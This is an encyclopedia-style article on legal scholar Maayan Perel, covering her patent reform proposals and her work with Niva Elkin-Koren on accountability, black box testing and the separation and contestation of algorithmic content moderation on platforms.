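# Maayan Perel: career and work on algorithmic enforcement and platform law

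## Education, academic posts and the move from patents to platforms

Maayan Perel is an Israeli legal scholar at Netanya Academic College who works on intellectual property and the law of online platforms, services such as YouTube or Facebook that host or distribute users' posts. She came to platform law from patent law and is known mainly for her work on algorithmic enforcement, the use of software to detect, block or remove material thought to be unlawful, with little or no human decision. She wrote much of this work with Niva Elkin-Koren, now a professor of law at Tel Aviv University. They have asked how outsiders can hold the operators of such software to account, tested hidden enforcement systems by submitting chosen material to them, and proposed ways to separate and contest the decisions of AI systems that police speech. Perel's more recent work deals with court orders against platforms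 and researchers' access to platform data.

### Degrees and practice

Perel studied economics and law at the University of Haifa and finished the law degree in 2008. She received a master's in law (LLM) from the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law in New York in 2009 and a doctorate in law (SJD) from the University of Pennsylvania in 2014, with R. Polk Wagner as her advisor. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (Perel, 2025) dates the economics degree to 2008, but a CV from about 2021 dates it to 2007, the year she finished those studies.

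The earlier CV also lists two positions in American federal courts, as an intern with Judge Mark Falk in Newark (2008–2009) and then as a clerk to Judge Sandra L. Townes of the Eastern District of New York (2009–2010). From 2012 to 2016, Perel was an intellectual property associate at Foley Shechter, a New York law firm. That job overlapped with her doctorate and her first research post in Haifa.

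### Three levers for patent reform

A patent lets its owner exclude everyone else from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. The US Constitution justifies patents as a way to promote the progress of "Science and useful Arts", but in her early work Perel argued that many patents do nothing for progress. Her first article, published in 2009 under the name Maayan Filmar, critiqued *In re Bilski*, a federal appeals court decision on patenting business methods. Her 208-page dissertation, *Reforming Patent Law*, identified three areas where the law could act: which subject matter is eligible for a patent, how people price patents, and whether the owner uses the invention. An article on each came out between 2013 and 2015.

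American courts recognize three exceptions to patent eligibility: laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. In *Reviving the Gatekeeping Function*, Perel (2013) argued that excluding whole categories misses what makes a patent unwarranted. In some cases the inventor would have developed the invention anyway, so the public bears the cost of a monopoly and gets nothing in return. In others nobody expects to use the invention commercially, and the patent is valuable mostly for the lawsuits it supports. She therefore proposed two further requirements. An applicant would have to convince a person of ordinary skill in the field that the invention would not exist without the incentives of patent law, and convince a businessperson that a market exists and that a manufacturer could meet the demand at a workable cost.

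An advantage of these tests is that they judge each invention individually instead of accepting or excluding whole fields, but they are hard to satisfy with reliable evidence. The "but for" test depends on what would happen without patents, and the applicant, who knows most about that, has every reason to call the patent essential. The market test requires a commercial forecast when many good inventions are still far from becoming products.

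Patent owners and licensees normally bargain freely over price. In *An ex ante theory of patent valuation*, Perel (2014) reviewed the methods they use, such as adding up costs or discounting expected cash flows, and found four features common to all of them. The methods predict financial gain and largely ignore the patent's quality, apply only after the patent has become a desirable commercial product, aim at one fixed price, and operate without a regulator's supervision. Perel blamed this arrangement for several problems. A weak patent carries the same exclusive rights as a strong one and is probably easier to produce, so an owner may do better with weak ones. Small inventors who cannot get decent license terms may turn to "patent trolling", living off aggressive licensing and litigation. Powerful owners can threaten an injunction to extract more than the invention is worth, or set a license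 fee so low that a potential rival doesn't try to develop a better technology.

Her remedy was to "price tag" patents on the day of issue. A special division of the US Patent and Trademark Office would assess each patent's quality and then attach a flexible range of permitted prices to it. Perel considered three definitions of quality: compliance with the statutory requirements for a patent, certainty about the scope and validity of its claims, and an economic definition on which a good patent covers an invention that nobody would have developed without one. She chose the first. The indicators of quality fall into four groups: eligibility, utility, novelty and non-obviousness, and clarity. The economic definition, which is close to the "but for" test of the year before, could affect the assessment only through the eligibility indicators. The more indicators a patent has, the more likely it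 is to meet the statute, and the higher the price its owner may charge.

The scheme makes sense only because the indicators give odds rather than a verdict. If the office could be sure a patent was bad, it should simply refuse it. Instead, it grants patents under uncertainty, and the price range would reflect how uncertain it was. It is unclear whether anyone can measure those odds on the day of issue. Perel relied on a study by the economists Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman, who found a strong positive link between signs of a patent's technological importance and its private value, as inferred from litigation and renewal rates. She granted that their measures were not hers, but the gap is wider than she allowed, because one of their four indicators was the number of citations from later patents. Nobody can count those at the date of issue, and Perel herself ruled them out for that reason.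 And if private value already tracks importance to some degree, the market reflects quality more than she assumes in her case for price limits.

*From Non-Practicing Entities (NPEs) to Non-Practiced Patents (NPPs)* (2015) makes the simplest of the three proposals. It takes up advice from the law professors Mark Lemley and Douglas Melamed, who had urged reformers to stop targeting particular "trolls" and look at the features of the patent system that make trolling profitable. Perel focused on unused patents. An owner who makes nothing can sue a manufacturer without fear of a counterclaim for infringement, and has little reason to accept a cross-license, the cheap settlement in which two companies let each other use their patents. Perel proposed a working requirement, under which every patent owner would promptly have to file proof of sufficient commercialization with the Patent and Trademark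 Office or show an acceptable excuse. She expected counterclaims and cross-licenses to become normal again, while small inventors could stay in the market so long as they promoted commercially useful inventions.

She borrowed the idea from trademark law. *Of Trolls, Orphans, and Abandoned Marks* (Bone, 2018) likewise notes that trademark law formally requires owners to use what they own while patent and copyright law do not, though even trademark law sometimes protects marks that their owners have stopped using. In patent law, the result would depend almost entirely on how the words "sufficient" and "acceptable" were interpreted. A strict patent office could penalize a university with an early-stage drug, and a lax one would accept a token product from a troll. Making a token product would not necessarily expose the troll to a counterclaim either, since the company it sues may hold no patent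 that covers that product.

### Haifa and the work with Elkin-Koren

In 2014 Perel became a research fellow at the Haifa Center for Law & Technology, where Elkin-Koren hosted her as a postdoctoral fellow until 2016. At first she kept presenting her patent work, in Haifa in June 2014 and in New Hampshire that November. By June 2015 she had turned to algorithmic enforcement, and she spoke at a conference in Oxford on "Are Algorithms Trustworthy Law Enforcers?", with copyright as the example. Her list of conference papers has no patent talks after that.

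Elkin-Koren had been working on the new subject for years before Perel joined her. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists talks on "Enforcement by Platforms" in Berlin in October 2008 and "Automated Enforcement" in Haifa in June 2009, as well as the Oxford talk of 2015. Perel is nevertheless the first-named author of the two articles that opened their partnership, in 2016 and 2017. Perel's patent work may have been useful preparation. She had already objected there to private parties exercising legal rights without a regulator's oversight, and a similar objection runs through the work on platforms. She still teaches patent law, and in 2020 she published "Recoupment Patent" with Miriam Marcowitz-Bitton and Yotam Kaplan.

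According to her CV of November 2025, Perel was a senior research fellow at Haifa's Cyber Center for Law & Policy from 2017 to 2020 and is a senior lecturer or assistant professor at Netanya. The author note in *Separation of Functions for AI* (Elkin-Koren and Perel, 2020) instead gives her rank as associate professor and places the fellowship at the Haifa Center for Law & Technology. The CV is later and fuller. The choice of center matters little for the history of her collaboration with Elkin-Koren, who was the founding director of both, according to a speaker biography on Cyber Week's *Prof. Niva Elkin-Koren* page.

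Two grants from the Israel Science Foundation supported Perel's work with Elkin-Koren after the fellowship under Elkin-Koren ended. The first, of 660,000 shekels, ran from 2017 to 2020 and paid for an empirical study of algorithmic copyright enforcement. The second, of 625,200 shekels, ran from 2021 to 2024 and concerned users' rights to study data held by platforms. Perel lists Elkin-Koren as co-researcher on both. The other awards in the CV are small by comparison, and none of those listed in shekels exceeds 20,000. Several joint applications failed, including one to Facebook in 2019 for a project on public oversight through tinkering. Elkin-Koren is a co-author of twelve of the nineteen published articles and shorter pieces that Perel lists under that heading from 2016 onward.

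### Netanya and Tel Aviv

Perel has been on the law faculty at Netanya Academic College since 2016, after brief teaching posts at the Zefat and Carmel colleges. She teaches contracts, intellectual property and patent law, and since 2025 has also taught a master's course on law and artificial intelligence. From 2017 to 2024 she was editor-in-chief of volumes 12 to 17 of the college's law review, *Moznei Mishpat*. The college's undated faculty page, *ד"ר מעיין פרל*, gives her title as "Dr." and lists her as head of the law school's master's program.

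Since 2022 Perel has also been a senior research fellow at the Chief Justice Meir Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation at Tel Aviv University. The center began work that October under Elkin-Koren, who had moved to Tel Aviv in 2020, so the two were again at the same institution. They co-edited a special issue on artificial intelligence and law from an Israeli perspective, published as Tel Aviv University's *Law, Society & Culture, Volume 8, 2025* (2025). Its articles cover subjects including regulatory sandboxes in finance, barriers to data access and the automation of dispute resolution.

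### Notice and takedown, safe harbors and automation

Perel's work on platforms presupposes notice and takedown, a procedure Congress wrote into American copyright law in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998.

Suppose a user uploads a home video with a song playing in the background, and the record company that owns the song finds it. The company sends the platform a notice that identifies the song and the video and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The company does not have to prove infringement, and no court reviews the claim unless the user objects and the company then sues. The platform promptly removes the video and tells the user. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake, perhaps because the clip is fair use (a use that American law permits without a license), can send a counter-notice under penalty of perjury and agree to face a lawsuit. The platform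 forwards the counter-notice to the company and restores the video after ten to fourteen business days, unless the company has sued by then.

A platform that ignores a notice risks losing its safe harbor, the rule that shields it from liability for its users' infringements if it meets set conditions. Ignoring the notice is not itself illegal. Without the safe harbor, a service with millions of uploads could face ruinous claims over what its users did, because direct copyright infringement does not depend on intent and American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringes. With it, a platform owes no damages for hosting the material, although a court can still issue certain orders against it. To qualify, the platform must remove material on notice, act on infringements it already knows about, have a policy for terminating the accounts of repeat infringers,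 and not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It has no general duty to look for infringements. European Union law has a comparable rule for hosting services, which covers all unlawful material, not only copyright infringement.

Platforms have a stronger incentive to remove videos than to leave them up. A platform may lose its protection from liability if it leaves an infringing video up, whereas removing a lawful one annoys a single user, to whom it owes nothing under copyright law's procedure if it handles any counter-notice correctly.

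This procedure suits notices that one person writes and another reads, but there was soon too much material to handle that way. YouTube said in 2015 that its users were uploading about 400 hours of video every minute. Watching each day's uploads once would take 72,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Rightsholders could not search that much material by hand either, and many hired firms whose software finds copies and sends notices in bulk. Platforms wrote software to process the notices, and some began to look for copies without waiting for a notice. Content ID, which YouTube introduced in 2007, compares each upload with reference files supplied by rightsholders. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its audience or directs the advertising revenue to the rightsholder, depending on what the rightsholder chose beforehand. A user who objects starts with YouTube's own dispute process,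 not with the statutory counter-notice.

Platforms now use similar software well beyond copyright to moderate content, deciding which user posts to remove, restrict, rank or keep. They remove some posts at the request of governments. Elkin-Koren and Perel observe that a platform acting on such requests also decides, in practice, what is illegal, and so does the work of both the police and the courts.

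## Accountability and the testing of hidden enforcement systems

*Accountability in Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement* (2016), Perel and Elkin-Koren's first joint article, starts from this double role of police and court. A few large for-profit companies decide what the public may see, and hardly anyone can make them explain a decision. Perel and Elkin-Koren define accountability as the extent to which decision makers must justify their choices, answer for their actions and bear responsibility for their failures. They judge it by transparency, due process and public oversight, and find automated copyright enforcement lacking in all three.

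Transparency is poor because outsiders do not know what material triggers a filter, how the system reaches a decision, who makes it, or how an affected user could influence it.

Due process means, at a minimum, that the user can contest a removal. The law provides the counter-notice for this, but *Challenging The Black Box*, an early description of the project on the University of Haifa's website, listed it among the review mechanisms that fail. Kaye and Gray (2021), in *Copyright Gossip*, help explain why a YouTube user might give in. The claimant decides both the user's first objection and the appeal, and can respond with a takedown request that puts a "strike" on the user's account. Three strikes may close the account. According to YouTube, users disputed only 0.51% of roughly 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025, and 67% of the disputes, or about 8.5 million, ended in the uploader's favor.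 These figures are consistent with the undisputed claims being mostly correct, but also with many users being afraid to fight them.

False copyright claims can also take down a whole channel. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) describes how the news outlet Monitori lost its YouTube channel over copyright claims against three videos, and reports that some people charge up to $5,000 to get journalism removed from social media with fake claims.

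Courts publish their judgments, so the public can oversee them by looking for patterns such as bias or repeated mistakes. Platforms settle far more cases, but outsiders see almost none of the reasoning.

Perel and Elkin-Koren describe technical, legal and practical obstacles to holding enforcement systems accountable. Code is technically hard to read, and software that learns keeps changing. The law may forbid experiments that could show users how a system works. Practical obstacles include the volume of enforcement. The project description discusses several remedies: voluntary reports such as Google's Transparency Report, better education of users, and mandatory disclosure.

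The last part of the definition, responsibility for failures, has no corresponding factor among the three. A platform could publish its rules, hear every appeal and let the public inspect its record, and still pay nothing for a wrongful removal. Even so, the article has found readers among copyright scholars and teachers. Burk cites it in *Algorithmic Fair Use*, and it is included in H2O's *Automation and the Law*, the syllabus of a 2022 summer school in Rio de Janeiro.

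### The argument for black box tinkering

In the 2016 project, legal bans on experiments were one obstacle among many. In *Black Box Tinkering*, Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017) made experiments their main remedy, proposing that members of the public test a hidden enforcement system by feeding it chosen material and recording how it responds. One precedent they discuss is the work of political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who submitted posts to Chinese social media sites to learn what the censors would let through.

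Their argument has four premises:

1. Disclosures are too many and too long for people to read.
2. People cannot easily interpret the code that makes the decisions.
3. Systems that learn from data change, which makes them unpredictable.
4. Most of these systems belong to private companies, which have few duties to disclose anything.

They conclude from these that the public cannot hold the systems to account by reading disclosures, and must test them actively. The complaints about too much disclosure and too little are compatible if companies publish long terms of use that few people read but do not disclose the criteria their filters apply.

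Ordinary users do not read what platforms publish, but specialists can analyze it with software. Erickson and Kretschmer (2019), in *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability*, describe how the legal scholar Daniel Seng analyzed 501,286 takedown notices and found three cases in which notices named the wrong copyright owner. Because one notice can contain thousands of requests, those three mistakes affected 380,379 requests, and Google complied with over 90% of them. Uploading a few test clips would not have revealed this. Information that overwhelms users may still be useful to researchers, so users' failure to read disclosures is a better argument for relying on expert readers than for giving up on disclosure.

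Code that enforces copyright is hard to read partly because the law is hard to translate into code. Copyright depends on flexible standards such as originality, substantial similarity and fair use, which a programmer has to turn into what Perel and Elkin-Koren call "codish" thresholds. But a threshold can be easy to understand once somebody reveals it. If a filter blocked every video with more than ten seconds of a registered song, users could learn most of what they needed to know from one sentence. A model that has learned its own criteria from examples is harder to understand, because people can learn little from its code without the data used to train it.

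Enforcement systems change over time, which is as much a problem for testing as for disclosure. A test result describes the system only as it was on the day of the test, so anyone who relies on tinkering must keep repeating it, and an individual user is unlikely to do that.

The premise about private companies is now the most outdated. Perel and Elkin-Koren could point to Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube, in which the court refused to make YouTube hand over source code. Erickson and Kretschmer likewise found that none of the studies they reviewed had obtained data with a company's cooperation, apart from notices in Lumen, a public database of takedown requests. But YouTube published its first copyright transparency report in December 2021. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, welcomed it for finally bringing some empirical evidence to the debate over filters, and took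 it as proof that platforms block too much. European Union law has also moved toward what Leerssen (2024), in *Outside the Black Box*, calls "platform observability". Companies now disclose more than they did in 2017, but users still cannot learn from totals of claims and disputes why a filter stopped a particular video.

Perel and Elkin-Koren's premises show that disclosure alone is not enough, but it hardly follows that proper accountability through disclosure is "impossible", as they write in their abstract. Testing is also insufficient, because it can reveal what a platform does but cannot force the platform to justify itself, which accountability requires by their own definition.

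### The Israeli experiment

The article includes a trial of the method on Israeli video- and image-sharing sites. The data date from 2013, the year before Perel came to Haifa, according to *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence, a wiki of empirical copyright research. The researchers made their own test material and followed it through the life of a typical upload: filtering at upload, the handling of a takedown notice, removal, and notification of the uploader. A university ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers informed the platforms afterward.

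According to IPKat's *TILTing perspectives 2017* (2017), an account of a talk Perel gave in Tilburg, the test material included a video protected by fair use, a non-infringing video, a video in which only the music infringed, an infringing image, and infringing videos with and without content that a system like Content ID could recognize. Some clips had paired controls so that the researchers could compare two uploads that differed in one respect.

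One such pair is the same footage with and without a copyrighted song. If a site blocks only the version with the song at upload, its filter has probably recognized the music. If it blocks both, something else must have triggered the filter, perhaps the footage or the account. If both versions go up, the site may have no filter, or its filter may not have that song in its reference files. The researchers therefore needed both recognizable and unrecognizable infringing videos.

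Suppose both clips are online and the site receives a notice against each. A site that removes only the clip with the song has presumably checked the notices. A site that removes both accepts the notices without checking them, which harms a user who did nothing wrong. If both clips stay up, the site ignored at least these notices. Removing only the clip without the song would be hard to explain except as a mistake. The last step is to check whether the site tells the uploader about a removal, because users who don't know about it can't contest it.

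| Practice | Video sites | Image sites |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered material at upload | 25% | 10% |
| Removed infringing material after a notice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Notified the uploader of a removal | 100% | 11% |

Some sites also removed lawful material when they received a notice against it. Perel said in Tilburg that sites had removed both infringing and non-infringing content without any specific standard.

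The sample of image sites appears to have been very small. One site in eight is 12.5%, one in nine is about 11% and one in ten is 10%, so each figure may describe a single site. Copyright Evidence presents the 11% as the share of image sites that notified the uploader after a removal. A share of 11% requires at least nine sites that removed material. If only a tenth of the image sites filtered and an eighth removed material on notice, there would have to be at least 40 image sites to include nine that removed anything. More likely, the 11% is one site out of all those tested, including sites that removed nothing and so had nothing to report. In that case, it is very weak evidence of whether image sites tell their users about removals.

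If one site in eight removed the material, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from below 1% to about 53%. Sampling error would matter less if the researchers tested nearly every such site in Israel, but one site's change of policy would still move the figure by 12.5 percentage points. The experiment can show that practices differed from site to site and that some sites removed lawful material, since one clear case is enough to show such removal. It cannot establish how common these practices were in Israel, let alone elsewhere.

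The study is also not mainly a test of algorithms. Three quarters of the video sites and nine tenths of the image sites showed no sign of filtering at upload, and where a site acted on a notice, an employee may have made the decision. Copyright Evidence accordingly describes the wrongful removals as failures of "human/algorithmic systems". Whether a person or an algorithm made the decision may matter little to users, but the article's argument depends on the particular features of code.

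Sjoera Nas had sent test notices before the Israeli study. In 2004 she put a nineteenth-century text on pages hosted by ten Dutch internet providers and complained in the name of an invented literary society. Seven providers removed or blocked the text, although its copyright had expired long before. Erickson and Kretschmer, who review both experiments, point out that Nas could not measure how much abuse occurs, because the notices were her own. The Israeli study has the same limitation, though it improved on Nas's by adding controls and observing the upload stage. Erickson and Kretschmer list it among the key studies of transparency and due process, and see a problem of procedural justice in the variation between sites.

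### Legal risks and the call for a safe harbor

Perel and Elkin-Koren took the word "tinker" from the computer scientist Edward Felten, who used it for people's freedom to understand and modify the technology they own. Most of the legal difficulty in applying this idea to YouTube arises because users do not own its servers.

To test a platform, a researcher must accept its terms of use. Facebook's terms at the time prohibited anything "unlawful, misleading, malicious, or discriminatory", and a disguised test is misleading almost by definition. Uploading someone else's song may itself infringe copyright. Sending a takedown notice is also risky, because American law requires the sender to declare under penalty of perjury that the owner has authorized the complaint. Researchers can ask the owner for permission or use works they made themselves, but testing whether a site removes lawful material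 still requires an unjustified complaint.

Two American statutes add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes unauthorized access to a computer, and a prosecutor or platform might argue that a tester who breaks the terms of use lacks authorization. Section 1201 of the copyright statute forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to protected works. It exempts some encryption research, but testing a copyright filter is a different activity. Section 1201 seems the lesser worry for the Israeli design because uploading a clip and waiting for the result doesn't circumvent such a measure, though cracking the filter's software to read it might.

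Another objection is that the researchers deceived the companies they studied. Perel and Elkin-Koren respond with safeguards like those used in psychology: ethical review, no more deception than the study needs, and a debriefing that explains its purpose. This is a reasonable answer for a test using a few clips, but less so for the widespread public tinkering they hope to see, because ordinary users have no ethics committee and thousands of uncoordinated testers could burden a small site and its staff. They also note that intellectual property law already tolerates taking products apart to learn from them in some cases, and in Tilburg Perel called for a legal safe harbor for research.

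American criminal law has since become more favorable to such tests. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who wanted to use fake profiles to check hiring sites for discrimination asked a federal court in Washington for protection from prosecution. The court held that merely violating a consumer website's terms of use is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and dismissed the case as moot. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who are entitled to information on a computer do not violate the Act by obtaining it for an improper purpose. It left open whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, count as limits on access. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy under which fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites do not by themselves justify federal charges.

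A platform can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract, and none of these changes excuses copyright infringement or a false notice. The safe harbor Perel called for would have to cover those risks too.

### Larger studies and access from inside

Elkin-Koren used a different method in a study of real takedown requests, also from 2013. *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement* (Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, 2018) examined a random sample of 9,890 requests to Google Search about material on Israeli domains, all from the Lumen database. According to Copyright Evidence's entry *Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018)*, 66% of the requests did not concern copyright infringement. Many resembled requests to remove unflattering material from search results. About 10% of the removals were questionable, and in 85% of cases the original material was still on the target page after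 Google had removed the link. Nobody filed a counter-notice, which fits the 2016 complaint about due process.

Test clips could not have revealed who misuses the procedure or for what purpose. But the requests don't show what a filter blocks before publication, and Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren had no controls. The main figure, 66%, may also largely describe one sender's habits, since a single sender accounted for 65% of the notices, according to Erickson and Kretschmer.

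In *Playing with machines*, Gray and Suzor (2020) worked on a much larger scale, collecting data on 76.7 million YouTube videos. They used machine learning to sort the videos into categories and compared removal rates. Kaye and Gray recount that YouTube was very effective at removing obvious piracy, such as films and live sports, but videos of people commenting on the games they played were unlikely to be removed over copyright. Such videos may technically infringe, but they are good publicity, and rightsholders often tolerate them. Gray and Suzor concluded that this heavily automated system still involves substantial discretion. Perel and Elkin-Koren's account of enforcement by code leaves out some of that discretion, which belongs to the companies that decide what the code should do with a match.

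But Gray and Suzor could not vary one feature of a video while holding the rest constant, so they could not be sure what caused a removal. Tech Policy Press' *Experiments are the best kind of transparency* makes the general point that statistical substitutes are never quite as convincing as real experiments. Removals are also only one form of enforcement, because many rightsholders take a video's advertising revenue instead.

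In a recent experimental audit, *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert (2025) uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode and recorded how Content ID responded. It flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers found the technology advanced and attributed the imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules about who may use Content ID. Copyright trolls drove the false flags, and major record labels got better enforcement than independent ones. Some of the missed videos may not be errors, since a rightsholder can choose to tolerate a use.

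The audit measures error rates on one platform, whereas the Israeli experiment compared practices across several but could not measure rates. The audit's uploads were private, which softens one of the legal and ethical objections because the public could not watch the infringing material. The audit also supports Perel and Elkin-Koren's doubts about code as an explanation, though for a reason they do not give. The main source of error is in the access rules, so someone who read all of the matching software's code would still miss it.

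People who audit algorithms disagree about whether outside tests are enough. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) rejects the charge that audits without access to a system's inner workings yield no general understanding, arguing that auditors use all the historical data they can get. That defense assumes that a company supplies the data or a regulator insists on it. A tinkerer has neither source of help and sees only how the system responds to the material he or she thinks to submit.

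The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) argues for independent auditors with legal authority to inspect proprietary models, mandatory reports of harmful outcomes, and a right for affected people to challenge decisions. It warns that publicly disclosing a system's criteria shifts enforcement from the regulator to outsiders who are not accountable for the results. Although the warning is about disclosure, it also applies to public testing. Someone testing Content ID can show that YouTube flagged a recording that anyone may use, while an inspector could open the reference file, see who had claimed the recording, and ask for proof of ownership.

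## Separating and contesting the functions of AI moderation

Tests and audits can show how an enforcement system behaves, but the platform still controls its design. In *Separation of Functions for AI*, Elkin-Koren and Perel proposed changing that design.

### One system for advertising and enforcement

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting speech. It does not bind a private company unless the company acts on the government's behalf or does something that traditionally only governments do. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a nonprofit running public access television in New York was free to refuse a video, because governments have never been the only ones to provide forums for speech. Courts have treated online platforms the same way.

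Some scholars, including Perel and Elkin-Koren in 2016, argued that platforms doing the government's work should meet public standards of accountability. By 2020 the two saw a difficulty with this, because a court must be able to identify a platform's public acts before holding them to a higher standard.

Elkin-Koren and Perel divide a platform's work into three functions. Matching users with content that keeps them watching is private business. Removing content when the law or an official requires it is a public function, and it is growing. Google reported 1,181 government removal requests for June 2010 and 25,534 for June 2018. Settling disputes between users and third parties, such as copyright claims, falls somewhere between private and public.

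In older software, a separate program could handle each function. A machine learning system learns from labeled examples, and the platform uses the same labels, user data and software for advertising, recommendations and enforcement. For example, the recommendation system may tag a video as "extremist" partly because of who watches it. If the removal system uses that tag, it may take down a lawful video because of its audience. Enforcement labels can also lead to bad recommendations, as when the recommendation system offers a video marked "borderline" to the users most drawn to extremism.

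These examples show how commercial and public decisions could contaminate each other, but not how often they do. Elkin-Koren and Perel acknowledge that platforms keep most of the details secret and that their own account relies on public information. Their claim that the functions are "inextricable" is therefore stronger than their evidence. Content ID, one of their main examples, also doesn't fully fit the claim, because YouTube could change the access rules behind many of the system's errors without having to separate functions within its machine learning.

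### Independent tools on the platform's data

As a remedy, Elkin-Koren and Perel propose separating the functions of AI moderation. A platform would have to install an independent tool that identifies unlawful material by public standards, while its own system continued to serve its business. The tool would run inside the platform's facilities, so the platform would not have to hand its data to anyone. They describe a full and a lighter version of this separation.

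In the full version, the tool has its own labels, goal and feedback from past decisions. YouTube would keep Content ID as a way for rightsholders to earn money from matches, and a separate system would look for copyright infringement. Pex, a company that identifies music and video across platforms, shows that an outsider can label works independently, although Elkin-Koren and Perel note that it serves rightsholders rather than the general public.

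In the lighter version, the tool starts from the platform's labels but makes its own prediction. Each time Content ID found a match, the tool would predict whether the use was infringing or fair. It would learn from the decisions of judges, or of human moderators working for institutions such as libraries and universities. If the tool classified the video as lawful, YouTube could not remove it. Because the tool starts from commercially biased labels, it will inherit some of their bias. But it can only prevent removals, whereas the full version adds a second system with the power to remove speech.

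Elkin-Koren and Perel concede three limits. Enforcement may become less accurate, since the tool may lack data on who watches a video or how fast it is spreading. When Instagram removed posts with hashtags that suggested nudity, for example, users evaded detection by adding accents and umlauts to the words, which their viewing histories might have revealed. It is also unclear who would own what the tool learns from a platform's data. Finally, platforms are unlikely to adopt such tools voluntarily, so the proposal needs legislation. Facebook reportedly turned down Utopia AI Moderator, a commercial product that Elkin-Koren and Perel use as a model for the lighter version, and YouTube could lose revenue from fair uses that Content ID now lets rightsholders monetize.

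They see the loss of user data as partly a benefit, because it pushes developers to improve accuracy without sacrificing privacy. That is right if the tool has access only to posts. But they acknowledge that the law might authorize it to use more data, and elsewhere in the article they describe how a platform could put people who watch extremist videos on a watch list. A government tool with access to viewing histories could produce such a list without copying the histories. Keeping the data on the platform's servers would not prevent this, so a statute would have to limit both what the tool can read and what it can report.

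Elkin-Koren and Perel do not include state censorship among the limits they discuss, although they would let governments or third parties build the tools. In a country with weak courts, the full version would give the government a filter inside every large platform. They mention a 2019 Singaporean law that lets the government order the blocking of sites that spread false news. A filter trained on such orders could apply them to millions of similar posts that no official had looked at. American courts would probably be suspicious of a mandatory filter that blocked posts before publication, but most users of large platforms live outside the United States. The main safeguard is the tool's independence, but Elkin-Koren and Perel say little about who would appoint its builders, who could inspect its training labels or how a user could appeal.

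The lighter version has a different legal problem in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to include in its main feed as expression. A law that stopped YouTube from removing a lawful video might therefore violate the First Amendment. A narrower law could let YouTube remove the video but forbid it from giving copyright as the reason when the tool had found no infringement.

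### Speech contestation by design

In *Speech Contestation by Design* (2023), Elkin-Koren and Perel turned from who removes speech to how a society decides what speech is acceptable. They begin with Manny Marotta, a history graduate whose social media accounts reported events from a century earlier as if they were news. On July 29, 2021, he posted about Adolf Hitler's election as Nazi party leader in 1921, with a photograph. Instagram automatically removed the post for violating its community guidelines and rejected his appeal, saying the post related to "violence or dangerous organizations". Elkin-Koren and Perel think Hitler's name or picture probably triggered the system by mistake, but their main complaint is that nobody could argue about the rule.

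Democratic contestation, as they define it, has three elements:

- People can object to the norms that govern speech and keep criticizing them.
- Public debate is open and inclusive enough to reveal where people disagree.
- Opponents share some common ground, such as a procedure they all accept, on which they can voice dissent and get a response.

Law provides for these partly through vague language. "Fair use" has no fixed meaning, so courts can adapt it to new cases and people can agree on the principle while disagreeing about how it applies. Law also divides power among institutions. The city of St. Paul, Minnesota, made it a crime to display symbols, such as a burning cross, that arouse anger on the basis of race or religion. Minnesota's supreme court upheld the ordinance by reading it narrowly, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1992. Each court had to publish its reasons, which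 critics could then answer and legislators could work around.

A machine learning filter derives its rule from labeled examples, which pair facts with outcomes, whereas a judge starts with a legal definition and applies it to the facts to reach an outcome. If Instagram's filter scored each post from 0 to 1 for its likely support of extremism and removed everything above 0.8, lowering the threshold to 0.7 would catch more propaganda but also remove more posts about history. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many history posts to lose for each piece of propaganda caught, and the filter applies that tradeoff to everyone. Its mistakes can also spread, because a wrongly removed post may become an example for the next decision.

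The comparison rather favors law. Elkin-Koren and Perel compare courts at their most deliberative with filters as they actually operate, but very few users could afford to take a deleted post to court. Machine learning can also take context into account. Elkin-Koren and Perel themselves suggest that data about users could help a system recognize when a student or teacher is making fair use of a work. A language model that moderates from a written policy can generate reasons for a decision, though these may not be what actually produced it. The more durable objection is that one company chooses the tradeoff, can change it at will and does not have to disclose it.

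Their main remedy, which Elkin-Koren had proposed in an article of her own in 2020, is "contesting algorithms":

1. The platform's system flags a post for removal.
2. A public system checks the post against norms that independent bodies, such as courts or civil society organizations, have generated.
3. If the public system also finds that the post should go, the platform removes it.
4. If the results conflict, the post stays up until a comparison of the two scores or a human reviewer settles the matter.
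5. Both systems learn from the resolution.

In Marotta's case, Instagram's system would still have flagged the post. A public system trained with the help of history teachers and museums might well have classified it as education, and the post would then have stayed up during the review. The larger benefit would be the record of conflicts. If hundreds of history posts produced the same conflict, outsiders could see that Instagram was treating reports about Nazism as support for it, which Marotta could not show from one rejected appeal. Separation of functions alone would probably not have helped him, because it covers only removals that platforms make under a legal duty, and Instagram was enforcing its own guidelines.

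This depends on the public system being different enough from Instagram's. If both had been trained on similar collections of extremist images, both might have flagged Hitler's photograph, and the mistake would have appeared to be independently confirmed.

Elkin-Koren and Perel argue that their design prescribes a procedure and no particular speech norm, which they hope will keep it constitutional. But the procedure cannot be neutral at the last step, when conflicts have to be settled. If the platform's employees decide, the platform keeps the final say, and if a public body decides, its norms prevail. If conflicts are settled by comparing scores, whoever sets the weights makes the choice.

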